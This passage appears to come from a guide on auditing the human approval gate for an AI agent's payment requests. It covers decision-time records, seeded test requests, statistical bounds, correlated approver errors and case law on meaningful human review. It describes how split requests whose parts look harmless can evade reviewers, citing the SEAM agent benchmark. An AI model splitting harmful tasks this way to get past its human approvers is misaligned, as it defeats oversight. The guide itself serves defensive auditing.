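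Approval also makes someone responsible for a decision. When a payment turns out to be wrong, the firm can ask the head of accounts what they checked, and expecting that question gives them a reason to check. Software can keep a log, but it has no job to lose and no professional duty to the firm.

Both arguments depend on approvers actually reviewing requests. A manager who has watched a colleague approve everything for a year knows the colleague won't question a request, so rubber-stamping weakens deterrence as well as detection. Green warns that holding people responsible for something they had no time to examine mostly protects whoever set the workload. Hard limits, such as a cap on each requester's spending, can also stop some misuse, provided the requester can't change them.

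Human approval is therefore better suited to a small number of requests, and software to the large number that wear people out. The supplier can let software approve small, capped payments to accounts on file and keep two people for the two-approver tier. If that tier produces more than six requests a day, the gateway holds the extra ones until the next day, and the operations director, who decides how much work the agent gets, has to explain the delay.

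## Testing whether the gate works

The laboratory supplier's log has two names beside every large payment, but people can approve a payment without checking the invoice. An auditor can learn more by examining the gate's other records and sending requests that approvers should refuse.

### Timing records at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses the company accepted for it and sent mismatches to doctors, who signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

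Internal Cigna documents showed more than 300,000 claim denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but wouldn't give details.

Every denial had a doctor's signature, so a list of signatures would not have shown how little review the claims received. The timing data did, and a count of each doctor's denials would have been enough. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which allows less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor did nothing else for eight hours every weekday. An auditor can check any approval gate the same way in a few minutes, by dividing each reviewer's working time by the number of decisions they made.

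Appeals would have been a poor guide to the quality of these reviews. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One patient who did was a physician billed $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

### Five figures and how they mislead

For each request, the supplier's gateway should save the card as the approvers saw it, the time each of them opened it, the linked records they looked at, their votes and their reasons. Neither the agent nor the approvers should be able to edit this log. An auditor can calculate five figures from it:

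| Figure | What it can show | How it misleads when read alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A sudden change, or an approver who never refuses | It depends on how many requests deserved refusal |
| Time per decision | Votes too quick to include a check | A card can stay open over lunch |
| How often both approvers agree | One approver refusing far more than the other | Two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree |
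| Refusals later reversed | Approvers who are too cautious, or requesters who win by persisting | It leaves out wrong approvals and refusals that nobody challenged |
| Overrides | Rules that don't suit the work, or one person avoiding review | A count of zero may mean that people have found another way around the gate |

Decision time is most useful for finding reviews that didn't happen. An approver who votes 15 seconds after opening a card hasn't compared the account number with a contract, unless they did so beforehand. But a longer decision time doesn't prove that the approver checked. The auditor should count the very short decisions instead of relying on the average, and see whether the approver opened the contract. If managers set a minimum time, approvers will probably leave the card open until it passes.

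Two approvers who each refuse 2 per cent of requests at random will agree 96 per cent of the time, so agreement on real requests is weak evidence that either of them is paying attention.

To find payments that bypassed the gate, the auditor needs a record kept outside it, such as the bank's list of transfers. Any large transfer without a matching approval bypassed the gate and is missing from all five figures.

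### Seeded test requests, step by step

Unlike these records, seeded test requests can show how often approvers let a harmful request through, because the auditor knows the right answer to each one. At the supplier, an internal auditor who isn't an approver could run the tests as follows.

1. **Choose faults that people are there to catch.** The gateway already blocks payments to accounts that aren't on file, so a wrong account number would test only the software. An invoice for damaged goods or for an order nobody placed would test the approvers.

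2. **Include misdescribed and split requests.** For a misdescribed request, the auditor adds a rejected delivery to the warehouse's records and has the request describe the delivery as complete. For a split one, the auditor sends two payments of €22,000 on separate orders, which describe the same machine in different words. Each looks proper by itself, but together they pay for the machine twice.

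3. **Check that the parts look harmless.** *SEAM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, pairs harmful tasks with harmless twins. Two people judged single pages that appeared only in the harmful versions, and said in just 2 of 144 judgments that the page alone showed a risk. When they saw the whole task, neither would have carried out a harmful version as asked. The supplier's auditor could try split requests on two colleagues in the same way.

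4. **Remove anything that gives the test away.** The amounts, invoice numbers and time of day should be ordinary, and the agent should write the request in its usual style. When Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as approvers, a program confirmed that no prompt contained a test label or words such as "attack" and "malicious".

5. **Stop the request from executing.** Before sending it, the auditor registers its digest with the payment program, on a list that the agent and the approvers can't see. The program discards any listed request after the vote. As a second barrier, the auditor checks the bank's pending transfers before their release the next morning. For a deletion, the target should be a dummy database with an ordinary name. Someone other than the auditor should keep a dated copy of the list, so that nobody caught making a fraudulent payment can claim afterwards that it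 was a test.

6. **Prepare for phone calls.** A careful approver may phone the warehouse, so the warehouse manager has to know what to answer. The auditor should also get the supplier's agreement first, since an honest company may not enjoy being asked why it has billed twice.

7. **Give the result and clean up.** Once both approvers have voted, the auditor tells them that it was a test and what they missed. The auditor then removes the false warehouse entry and takes the test payments out of the running totals. Approvers should know that tests happen, but not when.

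8. **Score each approver and the pair.** A refusal counts as a catch only if the approver's reason names the planted fault. Refusals for another reason, referrals and timeouts also stop the payment, but the auditor counts them separately. The pair fails if both approve. For a split request, the auditor scores the last part, when the fault first becomes visible.

Paired scores require two votes on every test. The supplier's gate collects both because it hides each answer until the other approver has voted. A gate that closes a request at the first refusal does not collect the second vote if the first is a refusal.

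The auditor also needs to know whether approvers refuse everything that looks odd, because an approver who did so would score perfectly. Harmless twins like those in *SEAM* would show this but would double the work. With less work, the auditor could look up what the approvers did with unusual real requests that turned out to be correct.

### False weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded tests for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was false. At many airports, under an EU regulation, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

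The system seems to improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which screeners found more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at airports that hadn't. The screeners also said it made their work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and there is little public evidence from real checkpoints because much of the performance data is classified.

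Laboratory evidence is clearer. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students looked for a rare T or O among similar letters, with and without 50 test images mixed into 150 ordinary ones. Four-fifths of the test images contained the same letter, either T or O. With the tests, students found that letter 79 per cent of the time it appeared in the ordinary images, up from 70 per cent, and false alarms didn't increase. They found the other letter 70 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent, which may be chance. In an earlier experiment, people whose test images all contained one letter got no better at finding the other.

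A firm that tests approvers only on damaged goods should therefore expect them to get better at noticing damage and perhaps nothing else. It should also expect a smaller improvement than in the laboratory, where a quarter of all images were tests.

Realistic test images are hard to make. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport, and the screeners judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a purse, where no attacker would hide one. The screeners judged 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag.

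Screeners at that airport found 88 per cent of the false threats. They probably find a smaller share of real threats, because unrealistic ones are generally easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on false threats also do better in certification tests. The supplier should likewise assume that its approvers catch a smaller share of real problems than of seeded ones.

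### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the two approvers together let through none of 30 seeded requests. If the true rate at which the pair wrongly approves such requests is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a gate stops all 30 test requests that it should reject, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at which it lets such requests through is about 10 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20. The result doesn't rule out lower rates. When no test request gets through, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound.

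| Seeded requests | Upper bound if none gets through | Upper bound if one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Whether 10 per cent is good enough depends on how many harmful requests arrive. If the gate receives ten a year, about one a year could get through, even though the gate passed every test. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 tests, or 200 hours of approvers' time at 40 minutes each. Few firms will run that many tests on people, though they can on software.

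The bound covers only requests like the ones tested, so thirty perfect results on damaged goods provide no bound for split orders. The bound also assumes that approvers behave the same way throughout, so results from a quiet spring may not apply to the last week of the financial year.

Small numbers of tests also make it hard to rank approvers. If one approver misses four of 20 tests and another misses eight, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a manager shouldn't discipline anyone over it.

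### Whether two approvers make the same mistakes

To see whether approvers err together, the auditor sorts the tests by how both of them voted. Suppose the supplier sends 60 over six months, with these invented results:

| | Budget holder approves | Budget holder refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head of accounts approves** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Head of accounts refuses** | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| **Total** | 10 | 50 | 60 |

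The head of accounts wrongly approved 12 of the 60 and the budget holder wrongly approved 10. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both have approved about 60 × (12/60) × (10/60) = 2. They both approved seven. With unrelated mistakes, an overlap of seven or more would happen about one time in 5,000 (Fisher's exact test, which most statistics programs include).

The correlation r from the earlier arithmetic measures how strong the link is. Call the four inner cells a, b, c and d, reading across each row. Then

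r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here r is (7 × 45 − 5 × 3) / √(12 × 48 × 10 × 50), or about 0.56. The budget holder stopped only five of the 12 bad requests that the head of accounts approved.

Some of this may come from a few tests that would fool almost anyone. Separating the results by type helps to tell:

| Type of test | Tests | Accounts approved | Budget holder approved | Both approved | Expected if unrelated |
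|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fault | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Misdescribed | 20 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Split | 20 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2.1 |

The split requests were harder, but that explains little of the overlap, because even on those requests the approvers shared five mistakes when about two would be expected. The auditor should look at what both approvers saw. If both cards showed the two orders for one machine as unrelated, the approvers were missing the same evidence. If one approver's votes regularly follow a phone call with the other, they may be conferring.

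Easy tests can't show whether two approvers tend to make the same mistakes, because the approvers will make too few. If each misses three of 30 tests, they will share at least one miss by chance 28 per cent of the time. If neither misses any, there are no mistakes to compare. Some tests should therefore be hard enough that good approvers sometimes fail them.

### What courts and regulators accept as human review

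European data protection law distinguishes real review from a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Paying a company's invoice doesn't normally have such an effect. But if the supplier's agent proposed to suspend an employee's access on suspicion of theft, Article 22 could apply, and the firm might have to show that people, not the agent, had really made the decision.

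The EU's Court of Justice considered a related question in CJEU (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

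The court didn't examine how carefully bank staff reviewed applications, so the judgment doesn't make a high rate of agreement illegal. But it does mean a firm can't rely on a later human step if the outcome nearly always follows the software's.

The Amsterdam cases are closer to an approval gate. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and two employees of a risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021, a district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

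Uber said that its staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company hadn't shown their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. The court could find no examples or figures for cases in which staff had contacted a driver after the first warning and based the final decision on that conversation. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

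The same court ruled against the ride-hailing company Ola that day. WageIndicator reports that the court again required oversight to be more than token and ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge decisions about them.

Later guidance is similar. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published advice that requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). In Britain, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires a reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis of the software's output and be able to override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. For example, the ICO says that a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated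 score may not be meaningfully involved. The ICO spoke to 30 employers and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions, Keystone Law (2026) reports.

In September 2026, a committee of the UK Parliament wrote that the "mere presence" of a human isn't enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on their judgment in the time available. The ICO (2026) plans guidance on AI agents.

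The largest fine so far in this area concerned decisions with no human review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber says that people reviewed every permanent deactivation, and it plans to appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

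The 2023 Uber appeal is the most useful of these for deciding what records a firm should keep. The court didn't accept two signatures as enough and looked for cases in which review had affected the outcome. The supplier should therefore keep examples of refusals, with what the approver checked, what they found and what happened next. If it has no examples after a year, seeded tests could show that approvers can catch problems, but not that anyone had considered a particular person's case.

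### An audit of the supplier's gate

The audit below covers six months, 480 real requests in the two-approver tier and the 60 seeded tests. All the figures are invented.

| Finding | What it means | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's list contains two transfers above €20,000 that never reached the gate. Someone in accounts entered them on the bank's website. | People can bypass the gate, whatever their reasons. | Have the bank require two people for any large transfer entered by hand. |
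| Approvers refused 14 requests (3%) and agreed on 468 (97.5%). | Neither figure shows whether they were careful. | Nothing on this evidence alone. |
| The median decision took nine minutes, but a third of the head of accounts' votes on Friday afternoons took under 20 seconds, with no contract opened. | Those votes probably included no check. | Hold requests that arrive after Friday noon until Monday, and recheck the payments that went out. |
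| Requesters resubmitted nine refused requests and all nine passed. Six had new evidence, such as a missing delivery note. Three had only a new explanation. | Six refusals worked as intended. The other three were either mistaken or worn down by persistence. | Have an outside accountant examine the three, and require new evidence for a resubmission. |
| One engineer used the emergency override four times for the same failing server. | The emergency has become routine. | Repair the server or write a normal procedure for it. |
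| The pair approved none of 20 tests with plain faults. | The true rate could still be as high as 14%. | Continue with fewer of these and more of the harder types. |
| The pair approved two of 20 misdescribed tests. | The warehouse had recorded both rejected deliveries, but neither approver looked. | Put the warehouse's acceptance record on the budget holder's card. |
| The pair approved five of 20 split tests. | Both cards treated the orders as unrelated. | Give the budget holder a list of everything the department has ordered that year, grouped by type of equipment. |
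| The auditor changed one digit of ten approved test payments, and the gateway refused all ten. | The binding works for this kind of change. | Repeat after every software update. |
| Engineers made three deletion requests, and the auditor seeded none. | The audit provides almost no evidence about deletions. | Seed deletions of a dummy database. |

The supplier should first deal with the two transfers entered by hand, because better cards and more attentive approvers can't stop a payment that never reaches the approvers.
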